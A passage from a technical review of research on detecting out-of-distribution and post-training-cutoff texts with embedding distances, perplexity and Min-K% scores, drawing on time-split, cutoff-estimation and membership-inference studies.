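All five out-of-distribution (OOD) groups had more distant centres than the normal texts did. Embedding distance still ranked three of these groups as more familiar than the normal texts, because their smaller spread outweighed the displacement of their centres. The reversal with house-number images has a similar explanation.

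The same thing could happen with news. If the Eiffel Tower collapsed, hundreds of outlets would publish reports with the same names, facts and quotations. The embeddings of these reports might form a tight cluster, and many could lie closer to the reference centre than an ordinary report does, even if the cluster's centre were unusual. This is an inference from the identity, and Saghir did not test reports of new events.

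Liu and Shu provide some support for the first step. They chose 30 US political events in advance and found that Reddit comments became more alike in the week of an event and the week after. The effect came from the shared topic and was gone by the sixth week. However, they measured how similar the comments were to one another, not how far they were from earlier comments. A large displacement would still outweigh a small spread. A detector could also average the embeddings of many reports, which would remove most of the spread and leave the displacement.

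### Equalising the spread

To test whether spread affected the rankings, Saghir moved every OOD point towards or away from its group's centre until the two groups had the same spread. In the worked example, each foreign text moves to √3 (about 1.7) times its original distance from the foreign texts' centre, which raises their spread from 3 to 9 and the mean squared distance from 7 to 13.

The change raised AUROC from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic chats and from 0.444 to 0.545 for hateful tweets, although the 95% interval for the tweets still included 0.5. It reduced AUROC for spam from 0.742 to 0.636, because the spam messages had been more spread out than the normal ones, which had helped the detector. The changes for jailbreaks and Civil Comments were too small to distinguish from zero.

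On Civil Comments, the toxic group had the larger mean squared distance after the adjustment, but the AUROC was still below 0.5. A few very distant texts can raise a group's average without changing the order of most pairs, so the identity explains averages better than it predicts rankings.

Equalising the spread can help diagnose the problem but can't fix it, because it requires knowing which texts are OOD. Saghir also tried a score that needs only normal texts and flags distances that are unusually large or small compared with theirs. It raised AUROC on Civil Comments from 0.468 to 0.502, but reduced it on jailbreaks from 0.748 to 0.666 and on spam from 0.831 to 0.691.

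### Where the reversal did not appear

The backward ranking depended little on the model. In 19 of 20 comparisons across five models, AUROC stayed on the same side of 0.5, and in the other it was exactly 0.5. The test on Civil Comments used a method fixed in advance and gave a 95% interval of 0.448 to 0.487. An earlier stage with fewer comments had been inconclusive. Ironic tweets also ranked backward against non-ironic ones, with an AUROC of 0.435. A nearest-neighbour distance on the same features did no better, at 0.415.

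But ten other comparisons showed no further clear reversals: the AUROC was clearly above 0.5 in five, and the other five were inconclusive. The first five included news on different subjects, at 0.687, and encyclopedia entries of different types, at 0.792. Reports of a new event share a subject, so they may behave more like these texts than like toxic or ironic posts. This weakens the case for expecting a reversal on news, but whole news categories differ much more in subject than reports of a building's closure and its collapse do.

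The study also tested only models with between 360 million and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Matching left only 62 held-out toxic chats and 18 jailbreaks, each set with an equal number of normal texts, and both 95% intervals included 0.5. The jailbreaks and the harmless prompts came from different collections, and matching by length does not remove that confound.

### Choosing a layer and a method

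A benchmark result can also depend on how well the researchers' choices happen to suit the benchmark's texts. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection (2023)* compares distances at every layer across four models and 186 pairs of datasets. The last layer, the usual choice, was rarely the best, and the best layer varied with the task. Picking the best layer required examples of the OOD texts, which a detector for unprecedented events would not have. Combining the scores from all layers did about as well as the best layer without such examples.

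More recent work on detecting false answers from hidden states also finds no fixed best layer. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the best layer was always an intermediate one, but it varied substantially between datasets and models. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) places the best layer between the middle and the end of the network. For images, *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) finds that no single combination of layers works best for OOD detection across datasets. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) finds that the success of Mahalanobis distance on images varies widely with the model's training data and fine-tuning.

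There is also no single best detection method. *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 methods on eight text datasets. Sixteen of these combined one of eight general-purpose detectors with embeddings from either BERT, an older language model, or a newer OpenAI model. LUNAR, a neural network that compares a point with its neighbours, did best on five datasets with the OpenAI embeddings. On text-message spam, however, it had an AUROC of 0.719, compared with 0.940 for DATE, which learns to spot replaced words in normal text. Li and colleagues attribute this to the obvious surface clues in spam, such as phone numbers and urgent phrases. If the spam was also longer than the normal messages, as in Saghir's test, length may have contributed.

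The choice of embedding often mattered more than the choice of detector. On Yelp reviews, the AUROC of LUNAR, a neural detector, rose from 0.652 with BERT to 0.945 with OpenAI embeddings. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, also found embedding quality decisive, but saw no advantage for neural detectors over simple ones such as nearest neighbours. The results in *NLP-ADBench* were mixed. With OpenAI embeddings, LUNAR's AUROC was 0.20 higher than that of a simple method based on local density on a dataset of emotional messages, but 0.07 lower on text-message spam.

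Neither benchmark's main comparison includes plain perplexity, but Saghir compared it with two distances on texts matched by length:

| OOD texts | Perplexity | Nearest neighbours on final-layer embeddings | Nine-feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chats | 0.591 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.760 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.398 |
| Spam | 0.298 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
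| Sports news, with world news as normal | 0.539 | 0.924 | 0.751 |

Perplexity did best on toxic chats and hateful tweets, but it ranked spam as more familiar than ordinary messages, probably because spam is formulaic and easy to predict. When the news subject changed, perplexity was barely better than chance, while nearest-neighbour distance was right in 92% of pairs. A sports report can be as predictable as a report on world affairs even when their embeddings are far apart.

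## Perplexity on news written after a model was trained

The collections in most benchmarks differ in source, genre, topic and often length. Time-split studies keep the source and genre roughly constant and vary the date. They score articles published after a model's training cutoff, so the events in them cannot be in its training data. On average, the model predicts these articles worse than a similar model with a later cutoff does, as expected if event novelty raises perplexity, but the increase in perplexity is usually less than a fifth.

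### Two models and one set of articles

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) ran the basic experiment on three collections: WMT, a public archive of news from 2007 to 2019; CustomNews, a larger news collection that starts in 1969; and abstracts of scientific papers. For each collection, they trained two 287-million-parameter models on equal amounts of text. The stale model's training text ended in September 2017, while the control model's ran to the end of 2019. Both models then scored the same 24,000 texts from 2018 and 2019, which neither had been trained on.

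| Test texts | Perplexity, control model | Perplexity, stale model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

These are perplexities per word. When a word consisted of several tokens, Lazaridou and colleagues added up the tokens' surprisals.

The control model is needed because articles from one month may be harder for any model to predict than articles from another. In these collections, months with longer documents had higher perplexity, the reverse of what Janga and Zhan found for short passages. Comparing only the stale model's perplexity on articles from 2017 and 2019 would mix such differences with the effect of training on older text. The stale and control models score the same articles, so the entropy term in their average surprisal is the same, and subtracting one average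 from the other leaves only the difference in divergence. For WMT this is 3.11 − 3.05, or about 0.06 nats per word. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so this difference is not due to the control having more to learn from.

The size of the gap also depends on how much recent text the control model was trained on. Articles from 2018 and 2019 made up 6.3% of its training text for WMT but 34.8% for CustomNews, and Lazaridou and colleagues give this as the reason for the larger gap on CustomNews. The 16% gap is therefore not evidence that CustomNews reported more unusual events. Someone running a detector has only the stale model, so they cannot calculate the gap. They could not distinguish a perplexity of 22.45 from that of any article that is slightly harder to predict than usual.

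The gap widened over the two test years. Lazaridou and colleagues also found it when they moved the test period back a year at a time. It kept growing when they trained models on text that ended earlier and earlier, back to 2012. On German news, the stale model's perplexity was 15.2% higher than the control's. Making the stale model 60% larger lowered its perplexity by 5.5%, but did not significantly change how fast the gap widened. By late 2019, the smaller control model predicted the news better than the larger stale one.

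### Which words become harder to predict

The stale model's performance deteriorated fastest on proper nouns and numbers. It did badly on names such as "Bolsonaro", "Pompeo" and "Khashoggi", people whose place in the news changed in 2018 and 2019. Performance on common nouns deteriorated more slowly, but they are so frequent that they drove the overall trend. Perplexity rose faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics.

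Lazaridou and colleagues looked separately at what they call emerging new words, which occur at least 50 times in the test articles and are either absent from the stale model's training text or at least five times rarer there. The 287 such words include "Novichok", the nerve agent used to poison Sergei and Yulia Skripal in 2018, and "Ardern", the surname of the New Zealand prime minister who took office in late 2017. Neither word was strictly new in 2018, so the category includes existing words that suddenly became more common as well as new ones.

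| Words in WMT articles | Perplexity, stale model | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 22 | 3.1 |
| All emerging words | 110 | 4.7 |
| First mention in an article | 695 | 6.5 |
| Second mention, with the first in context | 76 | 4.3 |
| Second mention, with the first out of context | 2,719 | 7.9 |

An emerging word is hard to predict the first time it appears. After that, the model can copy it from the context, and perplexity on the word falls by almost 90%. The last row applies to long articles, because the model could use only a limited number of preceding tokens. Current models can use much longer contexts, so an ordinary news article would rarely produce this case.

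Lazaridou and colleagues got a similar result in a reading comprehension test, where they gave models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained up to the end of 2009. Having the article made up for the missing year of training text, at least when the model could copy the answer from the article.

Emerging words explain at most half of the gap between the stale and control models. They occur 87,636 times in the 24,000 test articles, which is about 0.7% of all words if those articles have WMT's average length of 551 words. Even if the control model predicted every emerging word with certainty, which no model could do, the stale model's loss of 4.7 nats on each of them would account for only about 0.03 nats per word of the overall 0.06 gap.

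Some of that remainder may come from new events described in old words, as in the report on the Eiffel Tower. It could also come from gradual changes in what newspapers cover and how they write, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

### Three new words in a 500-word article

We can use the figures for first and second mentions to estimate roughly how much a new event would change the perplexity of a whole article. Suppose a 500-word article uses each of three emerging words six times. We assume that every mention after the second has the same surprisal as the second, and that the other words are as predictable as usual.

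| | Number in the article | Surprisal of each | Excess over an average word | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mentions | 3 | 6.54 | 3.43 | 10.3 |
| Later mentions | 15 | 4.33 | 1.22 | 18.3 |
| **Total** | **18** | | | **28.6** |

The new words add about 29 nats to the article. Averaged over 500 words, this is 0.057 nats per word, which raises perplexity from 22.5 to about 23.8. The total is the same when calculated from the average perplexity of 110 for all mentions of emerging words.

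Most articles would show a smaller rise because they contain fewer than 18 mentions of emerging words. The test articles averaged 3.7, enough to raise perplexity by about 1%. Even the rise of 0.057 nats is small compared with the ordinary differences between texts, which had a standard deviation of 0.42 nats per token in Janga and Zhan's 200-token passages.

The report on the Eiffel Tower might contain no emerging words, since "Eiffel", "tower" and "collapsed" are all common in older news. Like the mayor's rare surname, a single improbable word such as "collapsed" would probably raise the average even less than three emerging words do.

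Lazaridou and colleagues saw the same dilution when they tried to update the stale model during the test, adjusting its weights on each article in order of publication. This reduced perplexity on emerging words by 40%, from 110 to 66, but perplexity on all words fell by only 1.2%, from 22.45 to 22.17. Someone tracking only the overall figure would miss most of such an improvement, or most of a similar deterioration.

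### COVID-19 as a natural experiment

In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model for each year from 2011 to 2022, using only news and Wikipedia text that existed by the end of that year. Every model has 117 million parameters and was trained on the same proportions of news and Wikipedia text, so the models differ mainly in which events their training text could cover. One such event is the COVID-19 pandemic, which abruptly changed the news and introduced a new word.

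Drinkall and colleagues measured the perplexity of "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" as isolated words. Both words had very high perplexity in the models from before the pandemic and very low perplexity in those from after it. "Coronavirus" had been a scientific term for decades, so its high perplexity in the earlier models reflects rarity. High perplexity therefore doesn't show whether a word was rare or did not yet exist when a model was trained.

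A related test used the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. Drinkall and colleagues further trained the 2022 model on text from earlier years, a common way of imitating an older model. Even when that text came from well before the leaders took office, the retrained model had lower perplexity on their names than models trained only on older text. Perplexity on a single name can therefore reveal knowledge that the retraining was meant to remove.

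Scoring isolated words avoids dilution, but someone has to choose the words. "COVID-19" was the obvious choice after the pandemic began, but a detector for unprecedented events has to work before anyone knows which word to check, and an event like the tower's collapse may have no such word. High perplexity on a whole article can have several causes. For example, specialist vocabulary could account for much of Pythia's perplexity on the long-Covid articles.

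The pandemic also affected embeddings. In *NewsEmbed*, Liu, Liu and Yu (2021) built a model that gives articles on the same story similar embeddings. They trained three versions, one on articles up to June 2020, one up to the start of 2020, and one up to the start of 2019. They then tested how well each version measured the relatedness of texts published in 2020. The table shows how much worse the two older versions did than the newest, in standard deviations averaged over several tests.

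| Training articles removed | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | −1.74 | −0.79 |
| First half of 2020 and all of 2019 | −2.16 | −1.27 |

In English, removing the first six months of 2020 from the training data increased perplexity four times as much as then removing all of 2019 as well. The paper attributes the large increase to COVID-19. This is plausible, but removing those months also removed text about everything else that happened in them, and the versions with earlier cutoffs were trained on less text overall.

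The experiment measured how well the embeddings represent new articles, but a detector needs a large distance between new articles and old ones. The loss of quality could occur whether the model places pandemic news far from all earlier news or among older reports on influenza.

### Larger and newer time-split studies

Lazaridou and colleagues used models that are tiny by current standards, so their result needs to be tested with more data and larger models. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, used 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained seven models with 3 billion parameters from scratch, roughly one every two years, each on pages from all the months up to its cutoff. The last model, with a cutoff of July 2024, was trained on text from every month and serves as the control. The table converts their results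 into the percentage by which perplexity exceeded the control's.

| Test pages | While a model was the newest of the seven | Months after the cutoff, on average |
|---|---|---|
| News sites | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Wikipedia | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| All web pages | 3.8% | 17.7% |

The pattern holds at this scale, and the increases are of the same order as in 2021. A parallel series of models with 1 billion parameters showed slightly smaller gaps, so there is no sign that larger models fall behind more slowly. Li and colleagues trained the earliest model on about half as much text as the last, whereas Lazaridou and colleagues gave all their models equal amounts. The difference in training text probably explains little of the gap, because the older models were within 1% of the control on pages from before their cutoffs.

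News changed less than the web as a whole, which is odd if new events are the main cause. Another of their tests, which measured perplexity only on the proper nouns in Wikipedia articles, also casts doubt on that explanation. It compared passages that had changed since the previous snapshot with passages that had not. Averaged over later months, the gap was 8.3% for the changed passages and 6.3% for the unchanged ones. The split is imperfect, because a passage can be unchanged since the last snapshot and still be newer than an old model. Even so, changes of fact seem to add only a little to a gap that exists without them.

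*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes some of the other causes. It examines three large collections of web text that developers use for training. Over the years, documents grew longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics and parts of speech shifted. The mix of topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of a million popular websites and the number of distinct sites in the collections doubled or tripled. A detector that reacted to this shift would have been picking up a change in how the web was crawled. The estimated share of AI-written text also rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, in the two collections that extend that far.

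Thomas and colleagues also trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection. They wrote L(s, t) for the average surprisal of a model trained on year s and tested on year t, and subtracted that of a model trained on the test year itself:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The second term serves the same purpose as the control model. This excess surprisal grew smoothly with the number of years between s and t in all three collections. It grew faster when the training year came first, so a model trained on text from 2015 was worse at predicting text from 2020 than a model trained on 2020 was at predicting 2015.

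The asymmetry is better evidence of novelty than the gap itself, because differences in style or topic should make prediction harder in both directions. New events would have a one-way effect, since pages from 2020 still discuss the events of 2015 but not the reverse. New vocabulary and new websites would have the same effect, so events are not the only possible cause.

Embeddings also drift with time. Thomas and colleagues computed the average embedding of each year's documents and found that it moved further from the 2013 average almost every year. The drift within one collection could be as large as the distance between two collections. The embeddings mainly moved to a new location, with little change in how densely they were packed. In Saghir's terms this is displacement, which increases the average distance to the old centre. But a year's average can move clearly while most individual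 documents stay well inside the older range.

Perplexity also rises when a text is older than the pages a model was trained on. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, trained models on web pages from 2013, 2016 and 2020 and tested them on sentences from news published in or before 2011. Models trained on later pages had higher perplexity. The test sentences described no events after any of the three cutoffs, and the 2020 pages may well have covered some of the same events. High perplexity alone therefore cannot show that a text describes events after a model's cutoff.

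### Compressed news and a model from 1930

Studies of data compression measure the same quantity in another form. With an ideal code, the number of bits needed to store a text equals its total surprisal in bits, so a model that predicts a text well also compresses it well. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) reports that LLaMA and its successor, Llama 2, compressed texts from October 2017 to January 2020 about equally well. On texts from after LLaMA's cutoff, LLaMA's compression worsened quickly and Llama 2's only gradually.

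Each model acts as a control for the other, since both would have been affected if the newer texts were simply harder to compress. Llama 2's slow decline continued past its September 2022 cutoff, apparently without a sudden jump. Without such a jump, a cutoff would be hard to locate from one model's scores alone.

News from after the cutoff also remains very predictable in absolute terms. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (2026) tested a Llama 3 model on news from December 2025, which could not have been in its training data. The model compressed the news to 0.75 bits per character, compared with 2.58 for Zstandard, a widely used compression program. At six characters per word, including the space, 0.75 bits per character is about 3.1 nats per word, or a perplexity of 23. Grammar, stock phrases and the preceding text evidently supply most of the information needed to predict a news article,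 even when the events it reports are new to the model.

The rise is clearest when the gap between training and test is much longer. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They used it to score nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Average surprisal per byte rose for events after the cutoff, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

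Short descriptions suit this test because they mostly describe the event and contain little routine prose. The feature's format is also fairly uniform across dates. But the chart has no control model, so descriptions of later events may simply be harder for any model to predict. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of the model on modern web text, and measuring its surprisal on the same descriptions would help settle this.

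Some later text got past the filters, so the model has some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany, which may have lowered surprisal for events of the 1930s and 1940s. The levelling off is harder to explain. It suggests that surprisal does not keep rising as the world becomes less like the one in the training data, so its size would be a poor guide to how long after the cutoff an event happened.

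### Estimating a cutoff from perplexity

If perplexity rises after the cutoff, it should be possible to work backward and estimate an unknown cutoff from perplexity. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tried this with two sets of dated texts. One contains monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. The other contains 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. Their method has three steps:

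1. Compute the perplexity of the opening of every text, 512 tokens for Wikipedia and 256 for news.
2. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest.
3. Take the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for that source.

The Wikipedia set contains the same pages each month, which controls for differences between pages. The news articles change from month to month, so comparisons rely on averaging to even out the differences between them.

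The method worked for models trained on the Pile. Their perplexity rose on news from early 2020, when the Pile's web pages end. On Wikipedia, it was lowest for page versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy. For newer models, the estimates were often years too early. For example, RedPajama's perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia page versions from 2019, although its training data included a copy from March 2023.

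Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. New releases of Common Crawl contain much old text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia pages on other websites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ slightly. The training data can therefore contain many old versions of a page and only a few recent ones, and the model predicts the old versions best. One of the Falcon models had its lowest perplexity around January 2020 even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site from the training data.

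van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, checked such estimates for 13 models whose cutoffs are known. They took eight estimates from Cheng and colleagues and produced the other five with the same method on the Wikipedia pages. The estimates missed the true cutoff by 2.71 years on average, and every one was too early.

| Models | True cutoff | Cutoff estimated from perplexity | Error |
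|---|---|---|---|
| Five models trained on the Pile | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 months |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 48 months |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 months |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 63 months |

The average covers five Pile models that were off by half a year and eight others that were off by about four years. The Pile models were older and had simpler training data with one dominant copy of Wikipedia, so the method's early success was a poor guide to how well it would work on later models.

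This error applies less directly to news. Most of a Wikipedia page survives from one version to the next, so the month of lowest perplexity mainly shows which version was most common in training. A news article about a new event has no earlier versions. Cheng and colleagues' method gave the right answer on news, but they tested it only on models whose web data ended by 2020, because Common Crawl later stopped collecting the *New York Times*. Each monthly value was also an average over hundreds of articles, which a detector that scores one article at a time would not have.

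The probabilities of a few words can be more informative about a model's training cutoff than average perplexity is. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave each model a prompt such as "In 2021 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). They took the model's implied current year to be the first year for which the past tense was less probable. This estimate differed from the true cutoff by 0.85 years on average. Adding the month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, although the estimate for OLMo 2 7B was then January 2029, five years too late.

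## Telling a single text about an unknown event apart

The small rise in average perplexity after a model's cutoff is visible over thousands of articles, but a detector has to classify one text at a time. Two kinds of study come closer to that task. Some compare sentences that describe likely and unlikely events in nearly the same words. Others try to determine which texts were in a model's training data, often by comparing Wikipedia pages from before and after the training period.

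### The same words for a different event

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, gave five language models pairs of short sentences. Swapping two nouns turns "The teacher bought the laptop" into "The laptop bought the teacher", which has the same words but describes something impossible. In one of the four sets of pairs, the sentences differ by one word instead. A model gets a pair right if it gives the plausible sentence the higher probability. The last column shows how often people's average ratings favoured the plausible sentence.

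| Type of pair | Less plausible sentence | Pairs | Models, average | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and impossible | The laptop bought the teacher. | 128 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Typical and untypical object | The actor won the battle. | 395 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Likely and unlikely roles, small set | The criminal is arresting the cop. | 38 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely roles, main set | The boy tutored the nanny. | 129 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

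The models nearly always gave impossible events the lower probability, but they were less reliable when the event was merely unlikely. For example, only one of the five models gave "The craftsman taught the trainee" a higher probability than "The trainee taught the craftsman", although people found the choice easy. Accuracy on the main set of unlikely events rose with model size, but the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, reached only 0.84.

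These accuracies overstate how well the models would work as detectors, because a detector that receives "The boy tutored the nanny" does not also have the reversed sentence for comparison. It has to compare the sentence with unrelated ones, whose probabilities depend heavily on which words they contain. When Kauf and colleagues scaled all scores from 0 to 1, plausible sentences in the main set averaged only 0.06 higher than unlikely ones, compared with a gap of 0.38 in people's ratings.

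We can estimate how much the missing comparison matters from BERT's results on the main set. The scores of the two versions of a sentence had a correlation of 0.95, and BERT's accuracy on those pairs was 0.77. If both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the average gap between versions is about a quarter of a standard deviation. That gap is enough to rank most pairs correctly because the two versions share their words, which cancels most of the variation. Unrelated sentences don't share this variation, so the same gap gives an AUROC of about 0.57.

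Rewording has a similar effect. "The instructor purchased the computer" means much the same as "The teacher bought the laptop", and people's ratings of such pairs had a correlation of 0.90, while the correlation for the models' scores was between 0.27 and 0.56. Different wording can therefore change the score more than a different event does.

### When a word suits the topic

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 models on sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest", which is odd but possible, and "The cure for the disease was discovered by the medication", which is impossible. When only the impossible sentence used a word that suited the topic, as "medication" does here, every model gave that sentence the higher probability at least half the time, in both English and Mandarin.

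Larger models did no better on this comparison. Michaelov and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters throughout training, and none scored above chance at any stage. If anything, the larger ones got worse, even as they improved on the other comparisons. The test is small, with 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones, and covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living one can.

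Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, report a more favourable result. They wrote 70 phrases with four kinds of ending. "Chilling a drink using", for example, could end in "ice" (probable), "snow" (improbable), "fire" (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable). The probabilities from GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, strongly separated the four kinds and predicted people's ratings of how likely the events were. The models may have done better because Hu and colleagues did not deliberately pit words that suit the topic against possible events.

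These results suggest that a fluent account of an improbable event raises surprisal only relative to a similar account of an ordinary event. In the Eiffel Tower report, "collapsed" is probably less expected than "closed", but it still suits the topic because texts about towers often mention collapse. In a trivial report that the tower's operator has bought a harp, "harp" could easily be more surprising than "collapsed". The models' hidden states may contain clearer information, since *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) finds a direction in them that tracks people's judgments of how likely an event is.

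An event's plausibility also doesn't show whether it is new. Boys have presumably tutored nannies before, and most events after a training cutoff, such as an election or a football final, are entirely plausible, so even a perfect measure of plausibility would miss them. Testing whether a signal detects new events requires texts about things that really happened after the cutoff.

### Wikipedia pages from before and after training

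Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, assembled such texts to study membership inference, the task of telling whether a given text was in a model's training data, which matters for copyright and privacy. Their dataset, WikiMIA, contains 394 Wikipedia event pages created after the start of 2023 and 394 from before 2017. A model released between those dates cannot have trained on the newer pages and has very probably trained on the older ones. To keep differences in page length from skewing the results, they cut the pages to several fixed lengths and scored each length separately.

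They also proposed a score called Min-K%, which looks only at the least predictable tokens. With the sign reversed so that higher values mean less familiar text, it is

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) · Σ −log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over E, the k% of tokens with the highest surprisal. Shi and colleagues set k to 20 after trying five values on separate data. Their reasoning was that an unseen text is likely to contain a few very improbable words even if the rest is easy to predict.

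Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, which partly offsets the dilution in perplexity. In the seven-word sentence about Mayor Martin, 20% of the tokens is roughly one, so the score is the highest single surprisal, 3.9 nats. Changing the name to "Oxenthwaite" raises the score to 11.5, while the average over all the words rises only from 2.5 to 3.7. In a 500-token report, Min-K% averages 100 tokens, so "collapsed" has a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/500 if it is among those 100.

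The example also shows that Min-K% cannot distinguish a rare surname from news. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), it also tends to make the opposite error, mistaking unseen text for training data when the text consists of common words, as the report on the Eiffel Tower does.

Perplexity separated the newer pages from the older ones with an average AUROC of 0.67 across five models with 2.8 to 66 billion parameters, and Min-K% averaged 0.72. Both did better with larger models and longer texts. The averages include ChatGPT paraphrases of the pages, which were almost as easy to separate as the originals (for perplexity, an average AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.68). Paraphrasing would have lowered the AUROC more if the scores depended on memory of exact sentences, so they seem to depend on something that paraphrasing preserves, such as the subject, names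 or dates.

An AUROC of 0.72 is too low for judging single texts with confidence. At a threshold that let 5% of the newer pages pass as old, Min-K% recognised 22.2% of the older pages and perplexity 19.3%. The matching figure for a novelty detector is FPR95, which here is the share of newer pages that pass as old when 95% of the older pages are accepted. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.72 implies an FPR95 of about 79%. Under the same assumption, Min-K% would recognise 21% of the older pages at the 5% threshold, close to the measured 22.2%, so the estimate is probably not far off.

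### Separating training data from time period

Membership inference works only if texts a model trained on differ from texts it didn't train on. The two groups of texts in WikiMIA also differ in age, and three studies from 2024 show that age matters more than whether the model trained on them.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* These models were trained on the Pile, which has a held-out portion from the same sources and period. The researchers compared 1,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data with 1,000 that the models had not been trained on, cutting each to at most 200 words. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

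| Unseen passages | Perplexity | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| From the same period as the training passages | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| From the same period, but sharing little wording with the training data | 0.666 | 0.644 |
| From pages created in August 2023 or later | 0.680 | 0.719 |

When the periods matched, both scores were barely better than chance. Training on a particular passage evidently made little difference to how well the model predicted it. Replacing the unseen passages with ones from pages created more than three years after the training copy of Wikipedia raised the AUROC to about the WikiMIA level. Duan and colleagues also varied the time gap for scientific papers, from one month to about three years, and the separation generally grew with the gap.

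The middle row includes only unseen passages in which at most 20% of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data. None of these passages was from after the cutoff, yet perplexity separated them almost as well as it separated the new pages. Unfamiliar phrasing can therefore produce an AUROC of this size without new events. But the comparison doesn't rule out a contribution from new events, because they also cause unfamiliar phrasing when new names and facts break up familiar sequences. The average overlap was 13.9% for the newer pages and more than 30% for ordinary unseen ones. Duan and colleagues also point out that a recently created page may not be about a recent event.

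Their best result came from a score that subtracts the text's surprisal under a second model, much like the likelihood ratio. It reached 0.796 on the newer pages, compared with 0.680 for perplexity. The second model was a 2023 version of StableLM, whose training data was probably more recent than Pythia's, and that may account for part of the gain. If so, the method is more useful for checking an old model with a newer one than for checking a model that is already the most recent.

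Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, ran the most direct test of what Min-K% measures. They replaced the older pages in WikiMIA with Wikipedia pages from the held-out portion of Pythia's data, so the model had trained on neither group. The AUROC remained about 0.7. If Min-K% had been detecting training data, the AUROC should have fallen to chance, so the score was responding to the period the pages came from.

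A useful novelty score should treat an unseen page about an old, familiar event as normal. Maini and colleagues show that Min-K% does so to some extent. This is a serious failure for anyone trying to prove that a company trained on a copyrighted book, but it is better news for novelty detection. However, texts from different periods differ in much more than the events they describe, and the experiment does not remove those other differences.

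### Reading the date

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that some of those differences are obvious. They wrote a rule that extracts every date from a page and classes the page as old if all the dates fall before 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, the rule recognised 52.3% of the older pages in WikiMIA without using a language model. The best published method that used one, a refinement of Min-K%, recognised 43.2%. A classifier they trained on word counts from labelled pages recognised 94.7%.

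Because the date rule succeeds on WikiMIA, a good result there is no evidence that a model's internal computations add anything to the dates in the text. An operator who wants to know whether a report postdates the training cutoff should therefore check its dateline first. The rule's success does not prove that perplexity reacts to dates, however. A detector can do worse than the rule while relying on different evidence, and Das and colleagues did not measure how much of the model-based scores came from date tokens.

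The word-count classifier is not a practical alternative either, because it learned from labelled examples of both periods, and someone waiting for an unprecedented event has no examples of it. The classifier does show that the two groups of pages differ almost completely in vocabulary, so any score sensitive to vocabulary has a large difference to detect.

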